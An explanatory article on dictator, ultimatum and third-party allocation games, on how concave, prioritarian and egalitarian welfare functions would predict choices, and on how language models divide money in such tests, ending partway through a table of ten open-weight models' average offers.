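# Efficiency, equality and inequity aversion in language models' choices about dividing money and goods

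## What do dictator, ultimatum and allocation games measure?

Distribution games are short experiments in which one person decides how much money, or how many goods, other people receive. Economists use them to find out how much people care about others' payoffs, and whether they prefer a larger total or equal shares. The best known, the dictator game and the ultimatum game, take a minute to explain and involve only one or two decisions. Their appeal is mostly this simplicity, since participants have little to consider besides the division itself.

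Researchers have begun to test large language models with the same games, partly because firms and private users increasingly let these models make decisions about offers, budgets and scarce goods. The games may be a quick way to find out whether a model favours the largest total, equal shares or some mixture of the two, though some games reveal much more than others.

### The rules, and what a selfish player would do

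In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum such as $10 and decides how much, if any, to give to a second player, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator keeps everything.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of the $10 and a responder can accept or veto it. If the responder vetoes it, both receive nothing. A purely selfish responder accepts any positive amount, because it is better than nothing, and a purely selfish proposer who foresees this offers as little as the rules allow.

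In third-party allocation, the decision-maker divides money or goods among other people and receives nothing or, in some versions, a fixed amount that no choice can change. Because every option leaves the decision-maker equally well off, self-interest cannot explain a consistent pattern in the choices. The drawback is that the task shows only which allocation someone favours when they give up nothing to get it.

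### Why the standard game contains no trade-off

Efficiency here means the sum of all payoffs. (Economists also use the word in a weaker sense, due to Vilfredo Pareto, for any allocation in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Many very different allocations pass that test at once, so it is of little help in telling one chooser from another.)

By this measure, efficiency and equality don't conflict in the standard dictator game. The total is $10 whether the split is 5–5 or 10–0, so someone who cares only about the total has no reason to favour one division over another. A dictator who gives away half of the $10 shows some willingness to share, but hasn't put equality above efficiency, because the total stays the same. The same is true of an offer in the ultimatum game, where the total changes only if the responder rejects the offer, which reduces it to zero.

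A choice can reveal a trade-off between equality and total payoff only if the options have different totals. The economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin built a set of such choices for a 2002 article. In one, player B chooses between (400, 400) and (750, 375), where the first number is player A's payoff and the second is B's. The equal option has a total of 800 and the unequal one a total of 1,125, which is 325 more. By choosing the unequal option, B gives up 25 to raise A's payoff by 350, and ends up with 375 less than A.

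If B chooses between (400, 400) and (750, 400), B gets 400 either way, so choosing equality only takes 350 from A. That violates the Pareto principle, under which an option that is better for someone and worse for no one should be chosen. Rejecting an ultimatum offer is a more extreme violation, because the responder destroys both players' payoffs. Sharing a fixed sum, accepting a smaller total for the sake of equal shares, and destroying payoffs to close a gap are different acts, though people loosely call them all "fairness". Evidence of one is weak evidence of another.

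### Two formulas on one menu

Two formulas dominate the literature on such choices. In the first, from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, people dislike gaps between their own payoff and other people's, in both directions. With x for one's own payoff and y for the other player's:

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The parameter α is the weight a player puts on having less than the other player, and β is the weight on having more. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead (β ≤ α) and that β lies between 0 and 1. A player with β = 1 would throw away a dollar to shrink their lead by a dollar, which Fehr and Schmidt thought implausible. They put no upper limit on α. A player with α = 4 who is behind would pay a dollar to reduce the other player's payoff by $1.25.

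In the $10 dictator game, only β matters as long as the dictator gives no more than half. Each dollar given leaves the dictator a dollar poorer and narrows the gap by two dollars, so giving raises the dictator's utility when 2β is greater than 1. The formula therefore predicts that a dictator with β above 0.5 will give exactly half and one with β below 0.5 will give nothing. Real dictators often give something in between, and Fehr and Schmidt conceded that their linear formula does not fit those people.

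On the menu with a trade-off, the equal option is worth 400 to B, and the unequal option, (750, 375), is worth 375 − 375α. Since α cannot be negative in the Fehr–Schmidt model, the unequal option is worth at most 375, and B will never choose it under the model.

The alternative comes from Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*. In their account people want to help everyone, and the worst-off person most of all:

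V = (1 − λ) · own payoff + λ · [δ · lowest payoff + (1 − δ) · total payoff]

Here λ runs from 0, pure self-interest, to 1, a chooser who gives their own payoff no special weight. The parameter δ sets how much the worst-off person's payoff counts relative to the total. Setting δ = 0 maximises the total, and δ = 1 gives maximin, the rule that picks the allocation whose worst-off person has the most. For B, the equal option is worth 400 + 400λ(1 − δ) and the unequal one 375 + 750λ(1 − δ). Even a weak concern for the total is therefore enough for B to give up the 25, since λ(1 − δ) only has to exceed 1/14, or about 0.07.

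| How B values an option | (400, 400) | (750, 375) | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 400 | 375 | (400, 400) |
| Total payoff only | 800 | 1,125 | (750, 375) |
| Lowest payoff only (maximin) | 400 | 375 | (400, 400) |
| Fehr–Schmidt, α = 0.5 | 400 | 187.5 | (400, 400) |
| Charness–Rabin, λ = 0.5, δ = 0.5 | 500 | 562.5 | (750, 375) |

The two formulas are closely related. Charness and Rabin also wrote a two-person version in which B's utility is a weighted average of the two payoffs, with weight ρ on A's payoff when B is ahead and σ when B is behind. Rearranging the Fehr–Schmidt formula gives the same expression with ρ = β and σ = −α. In both models, people who are ahead give some weight to the payoff of the person behind. The models differ on the sign of σ, which determines whether someone who is behind wants the person ahead to have less or, if it costs them little enough,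 more.

The table also shows that a single choice can fit several motives. If B takes (400, 400), B may be selfish, averse to inequality, or concerned for the worst off, whereas only a concern for the total or for A would explain taking (750, 375). Letting a third party choose between the same two pairs rules out selfishness but doesn't separate the other two motives, because the equal pair also has the higher minimum payoff. A choice between (400, 400) and (750, 400) does separate them. The lowest payoff is 400 in both options, so maximin favors neither, and a chooser who picks the equal pair must want to close the gap or to keep A's payoff down.

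### What people do

When people play these games for money, most of them depart from the selfish prediction. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games put the average gift at 28.3% of the sum, with 36% of dictators giving nothing. Zhang and Ortmann rechecked that analysis in 2014 and, according to FORRT's catalogue of replications, *Dictator games*, found it robust with one exception. Engel had reported no significant effect of letting the dictator also take money from the other player, but they found a significant effect. The 28.3% average therefore applies to the usual game, in which the least generous option is to give nothing.

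Proposers in ultimatum games offer more than dictators do. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, summarise the meta-analyses as showing that the average offer is slightly over 40% and the most common is an even split. Fehr and Schmidt's survey of earlier experiments found almost no offers above half and only about 3% below a fifth. The same pattern appeared in an Indonesian experiment where the sum equalled three months' income. Responders often reject low offers. A 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen found that only 16% of all offers were rejected, mainly because few offers are low.

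The Fehr–Schmidt model can explain these rejections. A responder offered a share s of the sum is behind the proposer by 1 − 2s and accepts if s − α(1 − 2s) is at least zero, so s must be at least α/(1 + 2α). The lowest acceptable offer is 20% when α = 1/3 and a third when α = 1, and it stays below one half however large α is. To match the data, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have α = 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. In this population, a selfish proposer does best by offering about a third, which 90% of responders accept, for an expected 60% of the sum. Only 60% accept a quarter, which lowers the expected return to 45%. A generous ultimatum offer can therefore be self-interested, so the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot reject the offer, is the cleaner measure of generosity.

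Rejections are also ambiguous, because a responder who says no both closes a gap and gets back at someone who made a mean offer. To separate these motives, Charness and Rabin offered B the choice between (800, 200) and (0, 0) when A had done nothing to bring it about. On Fehr and Schmidt's assumed distribution of α, 70% of people should choose (0, 0), but none of the 36 participants did. This looks like strong evidence against Fehr and Schmidt's model, but Charness and Rabin interpreted it cautiously. Even when A had passed up an equal split to put B in that position, only 9% to 12% chose (0, 0), far fewer than ultimatum experiments would suggest. Something about the set-up seems to have discouraged participants from destroying money for any reason.

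Charness and Rabin's other menus, which students in Barcelona and Berkeley played for real money, are the most useful human benchmark for choices with a trade-off. Between (400, 400) and (750, 375), 52% of deciders in Barcelona and 50% in Berkeley took the equal pair. The rest gave up 25 of their own money and ended up behind A. When a third person with a fixed payoff chose between the same two options, 46% took the equal one. That rose to 82% when the alternative was (1200, 0), which had an even larger total, so these choosers were plainly not just adding up payoffs. In another game, 31% of deciders chose (400, 400) over (750, 400), which cut A's payoff by 350 at no cost to themselves. That was the highest rate of such behaviour in the dictator games, and Charness and Rabin point out that it includes people who simply like to come out ahead.

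Across the seven two-person dictator games, they counted 97% of choices as consistent with their account and 75% as consistent with aversion to inequality. Among choices where a theory allowed only one of the two options, their account was right 87% of the time and inequality aversion 46%. But when they fitted a single σ to all of B's decisions, it was −0.014, indistinguishable from zero. On average, people who were behind gave no weight, positive or negative, to the payoff of the person ahead, and a simpler formula in which people care about the other person only when that person has less fitted the data just as well. The average could also be zero because some people give the person ahead positive weight and others negative weight.

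In 2004, Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel tested the competing theories with one-shot games in which a participant chose among allocations for three people. They concluded that a combination of efficiency, maximin and selfishness explained most of the choices, and that theories of inequity aversion missed important patterns. They suspected that where the Fehr–Schmidt model did well, it was because the model often favours the same option as maximin.

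In a 2006 reply, Fehr, Michael Naef and Schmidt argued that the preference for efficiency largely reflected the participants, who were economics and business students. People from outside those fields chose the more equal allocations much more often. In another reply that year, Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels, who had their own theory of inequity aversion, reported games in which more people gave up money for equality than for a larger total. The first objection is the bigger problem for establishing a single human benchmark. Charness and Rabin's data provide weak evidence against it. Their Barcelona participants mostly studied economics or business and their Berkeley participants came from a wider range of subjects, yet the two groups split almost identically between (400, 400) and (750, 375). However, the groups had only 48 and 32 people and were in different countries. It seems safest to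 say that many people accept some inequality for a larger total, and that the proportion varies between groups.

### What counts as a language model's choice

Language models in these experiments receive no money. The researcher describes the game in words and reads an amount or an option from the model's reply. One of Araujo and Uhlig's prompts begins "You have $10 to distribute between yourself and a person", explains the veto, and asks how much the model proposes. The reply must give a reason, then the amount to keep and the amount to hand over. In another version, a user with $10 asks the model for advice on what to propose. Both replies count as the model's choice, although in the advice version "own payoff" means the user's payoff.

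A language model picks its words partly at random, so a single reply is weak evidence and researchers repeat the same prompt many times. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, gave several models Charness and Rabin's dictator menus 100 times each, with the temperature (the setting that controls the randomness) at 1. Araujo and Uhlig used 50 repetitions for most combinations of model, sum and type of player, each starting from a blank conversation.

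The resulting percentages look like the human ones but mean something different. If 52% of 48 students choose the equal pair, 25 people have chosen it, each for their own reasons, whereas 52% of 100 model replies is how often one system gave that answer to the same wording. More repetitions make the model's figure more precise but don't add new subjects or situations.

Charness and Rabin also asked Barcelona students how they would act in hypothetical games, and some of those answers showed more aversion to unequal payoffs than the choices students made for cash. Comparing a language model's unpaid answers with people's paid decisions therefore mixes the effect of who is choosing with the effect of real money. Horton and colleagues also think it almost certain that the training text of every model they tested included the Charness–Rabin experiment, so a model's answer to one of the published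 menus may partly reproduce the article.

Researchers also decide which replies to count. Araujo and Uhlig threw out answers whose two amounts did not add up to the total. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) first tested whether each model could work out what each player would receive, and analysed only the models that passed. Such filters are sensible, because the choices of a model that cannot do the sums are not evidence about fairness, but they mean that the results describe only competent, well-formed replies.

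Ross and colleagues then fitted α and β to the replies, calling them the "envy parameter" and "guilt parameter". Those names are at least a guess about feelings when applied to a person, but a language model's α summarizes which offers it rejected in its replies. Fitting also produces a value even when the formula fits badly. A model that rejected every offer would get a very large α, though no α can explain rejecting an even split. Saying that a language model "prefers" equality is similarly shorthand for saying that, with given prompts and settings, it picks the equal option more often than the alternative.

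## What would a concave or prioritarian welfare function predict?

The formulas of Fehr and Schmidt and of Charness and Rabin describe a player with money at stake, whereas a welfare function describes how someone with nothing at stake ranks allocations by everyone's payoffs. If a language model's choices follow one such function, its answers to a few well-chosen questions are enough to predict how it will divide other sums among other people. Otherwise, its choices in one task are a poor guide to its choices in another.

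### Four ways to add up payoffs

The simplest welfare function is the utilitarian sum, W = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, where each x is one person's payoff. It is identical to efficiency and does not depend on who gets the money.

A concave welfare function first converts each payoff into a score that rises more and more slowly, then adds up the scores. A common version is the isoelastic function:

W = Σ xᵢ^(1 − ε) / (1 − ε), or Σ ln xᵢ when ε = 1

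*Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) traces this family to a 1970 article by Anthony Atkinson, and many economists call it the Atkinson function. At ε = 0 it is the sum of the payoffs. At ε = 1 it adds the logarithms of the payoffs, which ranks allocations by the product of the payoffs. An extra dollar for someone who has x dollars raises W by roughly x^(−ε), so at ε = 1 a dollar counts twice as much for a person with $50 as for a person with $100, and at ε = 2 four times as much.

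The same kind of curvature for any smooth, rising function f is −x · f″(x)/f′(x). Wagner and Meir (2024), in *Distribution Aggregation via Continuous Thiele's Rules*, call it inequality aversion and apply it to a public budget that two groups want to spend on different projects. If 80 people back one project and 20 the other, the larger group's project gets nearly all the money when ε is near 0. The best split is 80–20 at ε = 1 and about 67–33 at ε = 2, and it approaches 50–50 as ε grows.

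Under maximin, W is the lowest payoff. A rank-weighted function of the Gini type is less extreme. It sorts the payoffs from lowest to highest and multiplies each by a fixed weight, with the largest weight on the lowest payoff: W = k₁x₍₁₎ + k₂x₍₂₎ + … + kₙx₍ₙ₎. The weights depend only on rank, so an extra dollar for the second-poorest person adds k₂ to W whether that person has $5 or $5 million. For two people, Charness and Rabin's formula with λ = 1 has this form, with a weight of 1 on the lower payoff and 1 − δ on the higher.

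All of these functions satisfy anonymity, which means that exchanging two people's payoffs leaves an allocation exactly as good as before. They differ on three other principles:

| Welfare function | Pareto principle | Pigou–Dalton | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | Yes | No | Yes |
| Isoelastic, ε above 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rank-weighted | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximin | No | No | No |

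Under the Pigou–Dalton principle, a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it narrows the gap between them, leaves the total unchanged and affects nobody else. For example, moving 3 units from the first person to the second turns (10, 2, 25, 5) into (7, 5, 25, 5). This is an improvement under the principle, but the two allocations are equally good under a utilitarian sum because their totals are the same. Separability means that the ranking of two allocations doesn't depend on the payoffs of people who receive the same amount in both.

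Maximin does badly in the table because it produces so many ties. It rates (750, 400) no higher than (400, 400), and it is indifferent to every transfer that doesn't reach the poorest person. When the choice doesn't affect the poorest person, all the options tie. A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-lowest payoffs, then the third-lowest, and so on, and it satisfies all three principles. But it gives absolute priority to the worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the example of a pill that could either cure a group of a serious chronic illness or keep one slightly worse-off patient's headaches from getting slightly worse. Under leximin, the pill goes to the patient with the headaches, however large the group is.

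Adding continuity, the requirement that very small changes in payoffs do not overturn a strict ranking, excludes leximin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any ranking that satisfies the Pareto principle, anonymity, Pigou–Dalton, separability and continuity must be a sum of concave scores. In a test, a clear violation of any one of these five conditions rules out every strictly concave sum.

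When ε is 1 or more, the isoelastic formula can't rank two allocations that each leave someone with nothing, because a single payoff of 0 drives W to minus infinity. Researchers who want to fit the formula need menus in which every payoff is positive.

### How much curvature does equality require?

Like the sum, the product favours (750, 375) over (400, 400), by 281,250 to 160,000. An isoelastic function favours the equal option only when

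2 · 400^(1 − ε) < 750^(1 − ε) + 375^(1 − ε)

The inequality points this way because the formula divides by a negative number when ε is above 1. The two sides are equal when ε is about 11.7.

The equal payoff that would be as good as (750, 375) shows how high that is. It is 562.50 each at ε = 0, about 530 at ε = 1 and 500 at ε = 2. *Simple Formulae for Optimal Income Taxation and the Measurement of Inequality* describes Atkinson's measure of inequality as "how much society would be willing to give up in order to eliminate inequality". Here, that amount is the difference between the total of 1,125 and twice the equal payoff. At ε = 2 it is 125, while choosing (400, 400) means giving up 325.

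At an ε of 11.7, a small gain counts more than 3,000 times as much for someone with 375 as for someone with 750. Extra money for the better-off person counts for almost nothing, so the function makes the odd prediction that a chooser with ε = 11.75 would take (400, 400) over both (750, 375) and (1,000,000, 375). Raising the larger payoff above 750 changes the predicted choice only if ε is between about 11.73 and 11.74.

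The 46% of Charness and Rabin's third-party choosers who took the equal pair would probably have let one person lose 25 if another gained a million. If so, the isoelastic function does not describe them. A concave function with a sharp bend at 400 could explain their choice if a dollar below 400 counted more than 14 times as much as a dollar above it. So could a rank-weighted function that gave the worse-off person more than 14 times the weight of the better-off one. Both could still rank the option with the million higher. The bend would have to be near 400, however, and a few menus with other amounts would show whether it is there.

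One choice therefore gives only a loose bound on ε. Someone who takes (750, 375) could have any ε between 0 and 11.7, a range that includes both plain utilitarians and people who care a great deal about the worse off. A researcher can narrow the range by lowering the 375 while keeping the 750 and the (400, 400) option fixed.

| Unequal alternative to (400, 400) | Total | ε above which the equal option is better |
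|---|---|---|
| (750, 375) | 1,125 | 11.7 |
| (750, 350) | 1,100 | 6.0 |
| (750, 300) | 1,050 | 2.8 |
| (750, 200) | 950 | 0.85 |
| (750, 100) | 850 | 0.17 |

A model that takes (750, 300) but refuses (750, 200) has an ε between 0.85 and 2.8, if any ε describes its choices. If a model refused (750, 300) but accepted (750, 200), its choices would not fit any ε or any other welfare function that satisfies the Pareto principle. Games that multiply each dollar given away before the other player receives it similarly vary how much money equality costs.

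An equal split of a fixed sum is far less informative. Every strictly concave function favors dividing $10 between two people 5–5, so the split shows that ε is above 0 but not whether it is 0.01 or 100. When the chooser is one of the two recipients, even an unequal split is ambiguous, because most choosers give their own payoff extra weight. If that weight is a, the chooser does best by keeping a^(1/ε) dollars for every dollar given. A dictator who keeps $7 of $10 could have ε = 1 and count their own payoff 2.3 times, or have ε = 2 and count it 5.4 times.

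Even a well-estimated ε may not carry over to other stakes. The isoelastic function depends only on ratios, so its threshold for (40, 40) against (75, 37.5) stays the same if every amount is multiplied by ten. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) reject this as a general rule in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, using hospital triage as their example. Doctors often treat the sickest patients first in ordinary times, but in a mass emergency they prioritize those most likely to survive. Echenique and colleagues derive welfare criteria that become more utilitarian as overall welfare falls, and also describe the reverse case, in which hard times increase the priority of the worst off. If a model chose equality when dividing hundreds of dollars but not when dividing tens in the same ratios, that would count against a constant ε, though not against concavity.

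The threshold also depends on what people already own. Adding 1,000 to every payoff in the menu raises it from 11.7 to about 39, and adding 50,000 raises it to nearly 1,400, because a gap of 375 hardly matters between two people with more than 50,000 each. The Kolm function, another of the families that Pardeshi and colleagues use, avoids this because giving everyone the same bonus never changes its ranking. Prioritarians usually consider a person's lifetime well-being, which a small experiment barely affects. A chooser who insists on equality in a $10 game is either judging the recipients' well-being by the game alone or following some simpler norm about sharing.

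### Less benefit, or more weight?

There are two different reasons to value a dollar more when it goes to a poorer person. The first is that the dollar may do the poorer person more good, as when it buys a meal instead of a slightly better seat at the theatre. Utilitarians accept this reason because they add up well-being, and each extra dollar can add less well-being than the last. The second reason, which is prioritarian, is that a benefit of the same size matters more morally when the person who gets it is worse off.

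Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, separated the two by measuring benefits instead of resources. Each unit in his examples is "a roughly equal benefit", so someone who rises from 99 to 100 gains as much as someone who rises from 9 to 10. He noted that the units therefore cannot be equal amounts of resources, which usually benefit people more when they have less.

Choices about money cannot separate the two reasons. Suppose that x dollars produce well-being u = x^(1 − a), and that society scores this well-being as u^(1 − b), with a and b both between 0 and 1. The combined score is x^((1 − a)(1 − b)), which is an isoelastic function of money with

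ε = a + b − ab

A utilitarian with a = 0.5 and b = 0 has an ε of 0.5. A prioritarian with a = 0 and b = 0.5, who thinks an extra dollar is as useful to a rich person as to a poor one, has the same ε and makes the same choice from every menu of dollar amounts. Whether the curvature is in utility or in the welfare function still matters for policy. *Concavity of Utility, Concavity of Welfare, and Redistribution of Income* (Kaplow, 2003) found that curvature in people's utility affects the value of redistributing income simply and directly, while curvature in the welfare function has a subtler and sometimes minor effect.

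A task that states well-being directly would do better. Parfit's opening example, which he took from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, could almost serve as one. A family can move to a city, where a child with a painful disability would get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the other, healthy child would flourish. Parfit wrote the children's well-being as (20, 10) in the city and (25, 9) in the suburb, with the healthy child first. A utilitarian chooses the suburb because its total is higher, 34 against 30. Priority for the worse-off child is a reason to choose the city, but diminishing returns are not, because the numbers already stand for well-being. An isoelastic function over well-being would need an ε of about 1.9 to favor the city, although Parfit warned against reading such figures as precise.

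The method works only if the model treats the points as amounts of well-being. If it treats "10 points of well-being" much like $10, it may again assume diminishing returns. *Antiprioritarianism* (Greaves, 2015) describes a version of this difficulty in philosophy, called the "content problem". The prioritarian claim is hard to state precisely because doing so requires a notion of how much well-being someone has. Greaves writes that some prioritarians have responded by using von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, a scale derived from choices between gambles.

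This suggests a second task, in which the model first judges whether 400 for certain or an even chance of 750 or 375 would be better for one person, then chooses between (400, 400) and (750, 375) for two people. If the diminishing benefit of money is enough to justify the equal allocation, it should also justify the certain 400, because the amounts and their proportions are the same. If a model recommends the gamble but chooses the equal allocation, diminishing benefit alone cannot explain both answers. This inference relies on a contested assumption, which philosophers call Bernoulli, that the best gamble for a person is the one with the highest expected well-being. The result also would not show that the model gives priority to the worse off, because a dislike of inequality would produce the same answers.

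### Equality or priority?

What Parfit called the Principle of Equality holds that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. The Priority View holds only that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Parfit compared this to people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Similarly, a prioritarian gives weight to how badly off someone is in absolute terms, not relative to others.

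Egalitarianism and prioritarianism often recommend the same thing. Parfit imagined a world whose two halves are unaware of each other. In one version half the people are at 100 and half at 200, and in the other everyone is at 145. Many people think the second version is better, although its average is lower. An egalitarian can say that the inequality in the first version outweighs its higher average. A prioritarian can say that the worse-off half's gain from 100 to 145 matters more than the better-off half's larger loss from 200 to 145. An isoelastic welfare function also ranks the second version higher when ε is above roughly 0.6.

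A concave welfare function can always be interpreted as either prioritarian or egalitarian. The Decomposition Theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that any ranking that satisfies the Pareto principle, anonymity, Pigou–Dalton and continuity can be written as total well-being minus some measure of inequality. At ε = 2, for instance, one can score (750, 375) as 1,125 − 125 and (400, 400) as 800 − 0. So even if a total and an inequality penalty together predict a model's choices well, the model may be prioritarian rather than egalitarian.

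Parfit's main argument for taking the distinction seriously is the levelling-down objection. Suppose a natural disaster reduces the better off to the level of the worse off and helps nobody. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to regard the disaster as an improvement in one respect, because it removes the inequality. By the same logic, blinding everyone who can see would be in one way good, even if it did nothing for the blind. Parfit thought many people would find this monstrous or absurd. The Priority View avoids the objection because, on that view, a change that benefits nobody is in no way good.

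Egalitarians disagree about such cases. Strong egalitarians, in Parfit's terms, think that levelling down sometimes makes things better overall, so they reject the Pareto principle. Moderates think that the loss of well-being always outweighs the gain in equality, so their overall rankings satisfy the principle. Parfit (2012) argued that the moderate view is still open to objection, because a theory can be wrong about which facts count in favour of an outcome even when its final verdicts are acceptable.

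The philosopher Larry Temkin gives the best-known egalitarian reply. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he traces most of the objection's force to a principle he calls the Slogan, that one situation cannot be worse than another if it is worse for no one. He thinks the Slogan is false, and gives the example of two worlds in which saints fare equally well but the wicked fare better in the second. The second world is worse for no one, yet people who believe in proportional justice will think it worse in at least one respect.

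Temkin also borrows an argument from Ingmar Persson, who pointed out that prioritarians themselves break with the spirit of the Slogan. They believe that a benefit to a badly off person improves the world more than an equal benefit to a well-off person. If the value of an outcome can depend on something besides how much people gain or lose, it is less obvious why it could not also depend on equality. Temkin openly accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is. He still thinks it would be wrong to blind anyone, because equality is not the only thing that matters.

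The reply seems to successfully defend the coherence of egalitarianism. Someone who rejects the Slogan can accept that levelling down is better in one respect, and Parfit did not consider the objection decisive. But the dispute is mostly about reasons, and an allocation task records only the final choice. A moderate egalitarian and a prioritarian will both choose (750, 400) over (400, 400). A model that prefers the equal pair behaves like a strong egalitarian, which goes further than Temkin's claim that equality matters to some extent.

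Parfit also stressed that a large enough benefit to the better off can outweigh a loss to the worse off. The isoelastic function fits this view badly when ε is above 1. At ε = 2, if two people have 400 each and one of them falls to 200, no gain to the other can make up for the loss. A high fitted ε is therefore closer to maximin than to Parfit's view.

### Adding a person whom the choice does not affect

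Equality and priority can predict different choices when a third person gets the same payoff in both options. Suppose the options for the other two people are (4, 6) and (3, 8), and a rank-weighted function uses weights of 5, 3 and 1 from worst off to best off.

| Third person's payoff | W with (4, 6) | W with (3, 8) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5·0 + 3·4 + 1·6 = 18 | 5·0 + 3·3 + 1·8 = 17 | (4, 6) |
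| 10 | 5·4 + 3·6 + 1·10 = 48 | 5·3 + 3·8 + 1·10 = 49 | (3, 8) |

Moving from (4, 6) to (3, 8) takes 1 from one person and gives 2 to the other. If a third person has 0, these two hold the second and third ranks from the bottom, so the loss counts 3, the gain counts 2, and (4, 6) ranks higher. If the third person has 10, they hold the first and second ranks, so the loss counts 5, the gain counts 6, and (3, 8) ranks higher. The ranking of the two divisions therefore depends on what the third person has, even though the move doesn't change that amount.

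With a concave sum, the third person contributes the same score to both options and drops out of the comparison. These particular numbers have equal products, 24 in each case, so the isoelastic function favours (3, 8) for any ε below 1 and (4, 6) for any ε above 1, whatever the third person has. (In a real test it would be wise to give the third person 1 instead of 0, to avoid the problem with zeros. The rank-weighted function still reverses.)

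Parfit's Egyptology argument is the usual case for separability. Under average utilitarianism, the value of having a child today depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, but he thought research in Egyptology could not be relevant to that decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the argument to rank weights. In its example, Able and Baker are at (50, 100) or (54, 90), and a third man, Rick, lives far away. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the second option is better if Rick is at 70 and worse if he is at 10.

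Not everyone finds this absurd. Lara Buchak argues that someone choosing with an equal chance of being any member of the population should give extra weight to the worse possibilities. The weights then depend on rank, which violates separability. Buchak (2023) calls this view relative priority and offers it as an alternative for people who prefer equal distributions but do not think inequality is bad in itself. A reversal in a model's choices would therefore rule out concave sums without showing that the choices are confused, or even that they are egalitarian in Parfit's sense.

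### What would rule out a concave welfare function

The clearest evidence against a concave or prioritarian welfare function would be a Pareto-inferior choice, such as (400, 400) over (750, 400) by a chooser who has nothing to gain. No value of ε permits this choice, and neither do rank weights. However, the second person, who gets 400 either way, might be unhappy to learn that someone else got 750, which would make the unequal option worse for that person. Telling the model that the recipients will never learn of each other, as in Parfit's divided world, rules out this explanation. Rejected ultimatum offers are a less clear test because they may be retaliation.

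The second kind of counterevidence is a reversal caused by changing an unaffected person's payoff, which takes more replies to establish. If a model picks (4, 6) in 80 of 100 replies when the third person has 1 and in 74 when that person has 10, the drop could easily be chance, whereas a drop to 30 could not. The third person's payoff should also suggest nothing about the other two people's wealth. If the third person's 10 leads the model to infer that everyone in the story is comfortable, it may change its answer in a way that a concave function over total wealth would allow.

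Finally, a concave welfare function predicts the same choice when two people swap places, a property called anonymity. A model violates anonymity if it accepts (750, 375) when Alice gets the 750 but insists on (400, 400) when Bob would get it. This test is fair only if the description gives no reason to treat the two differently. If a model is told that Bob is rich and Alice is in debt, it may be right to care who gets the larger sum, because the payoffs then leave out most of what determines how well off each of them is. In games where the model plays for itself or advises a user, favouring one side is part of the role. Choices that violate anonymity there can still fit a concave function that puts extra weight on one person, which is no longer an impartial welfare function but still predicts choices.

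## Do models share a fixed sum equally?

Most language models tested in fixed-sum dictator games share the money when they could keep all of it, although how much they share depends heavily on the prompt. Because the sum is fixed, these games cannot show how far a model would reduce the total to make the shares more equal. The stronger claim that models are more averse to inequality than people are rests mainly on parameter estimates that games of this kind cannot support.

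### Ten models and a pot to divide

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It left out closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude because other researchers could not reliably repeat the experiment on them. The ten were three models from Mistral, three versions of Microsoft's Phi 4, Google's Gemma 3, AllenAI's OLMo 2, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. All but the two Llama models are small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

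The prompt came in three versions. In the first, a pot "must be divided between us", and the model chooses the proportion p to offer "me". In the second, the model is Player A in a bargaining game with Player B. In the third, the model advises Player A in the same game, and the prompt states that Player A's objective is to get as many points as possible. The researchers varied the size of the pot, asked for a reason in only some prompts, and analysed 120 replies from each model.

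In their game, the recipient can reject the offer, but the dictator then keeps the whole pot. Unlike in the ultimatum game, rejection hurts only the recipient, so a selfish dictator should offer zero, as in the standard dictator game.

The talk of accepting and rejecting makes the game easy to mistake for an ultimatum game, and some of the models' stated reasons suggest this mistake. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40% partly by saying that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That would be a good reason in an ultimatum game, but in this game the dictator loses money when the recipient accepts. Gemma 3 wrote "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing", although it would have received at least as much if the recipient had refused. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, but if Phi 4's is accurate, its 40% offer was partly a misjudged bid and is only weak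 evidence of a concern for fairness.

As a check, Cook and colleagues ran a "pie game", in which Player A divides the pot into two shares and Player B picks one. A selfish Player A should make the shares equal, because B will take the larger. All eight models tested came close to half. Mistral Small 3.1 was furthest from it, with averages between about 52% and 60% depending on the prompt. Fairness, self-interest and a habit of answering 0.5 all lead to an equal split, so the check cannot identify a model that answers 0.5 to everything. It is most useful for Gemma 3, which made nearly equal shares here but offered nothing in the dictator game, so its zeros there are unlikely to be a mere habit.

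### What the models offered

The table gives each model's average offer in the dictator game, as a percentage of the pot, when the prompt did not ask for a reason. Each figure is the sum of coefficients from Cook and colleagues' regressions, leaving out the size of the pot, which the researchers found made no meaningful difference.

| Model | "Between us" | "You are Player A" | Advice to Player A |
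|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 51 | 54 | 53 |
| Phi 4 | 54 | 45 | 52 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 49 | 49 | 44 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46 | 45 | 1 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36 | 44 | 30 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34 | 47 | 35 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 29 | 51 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20 | 2 | 2 |
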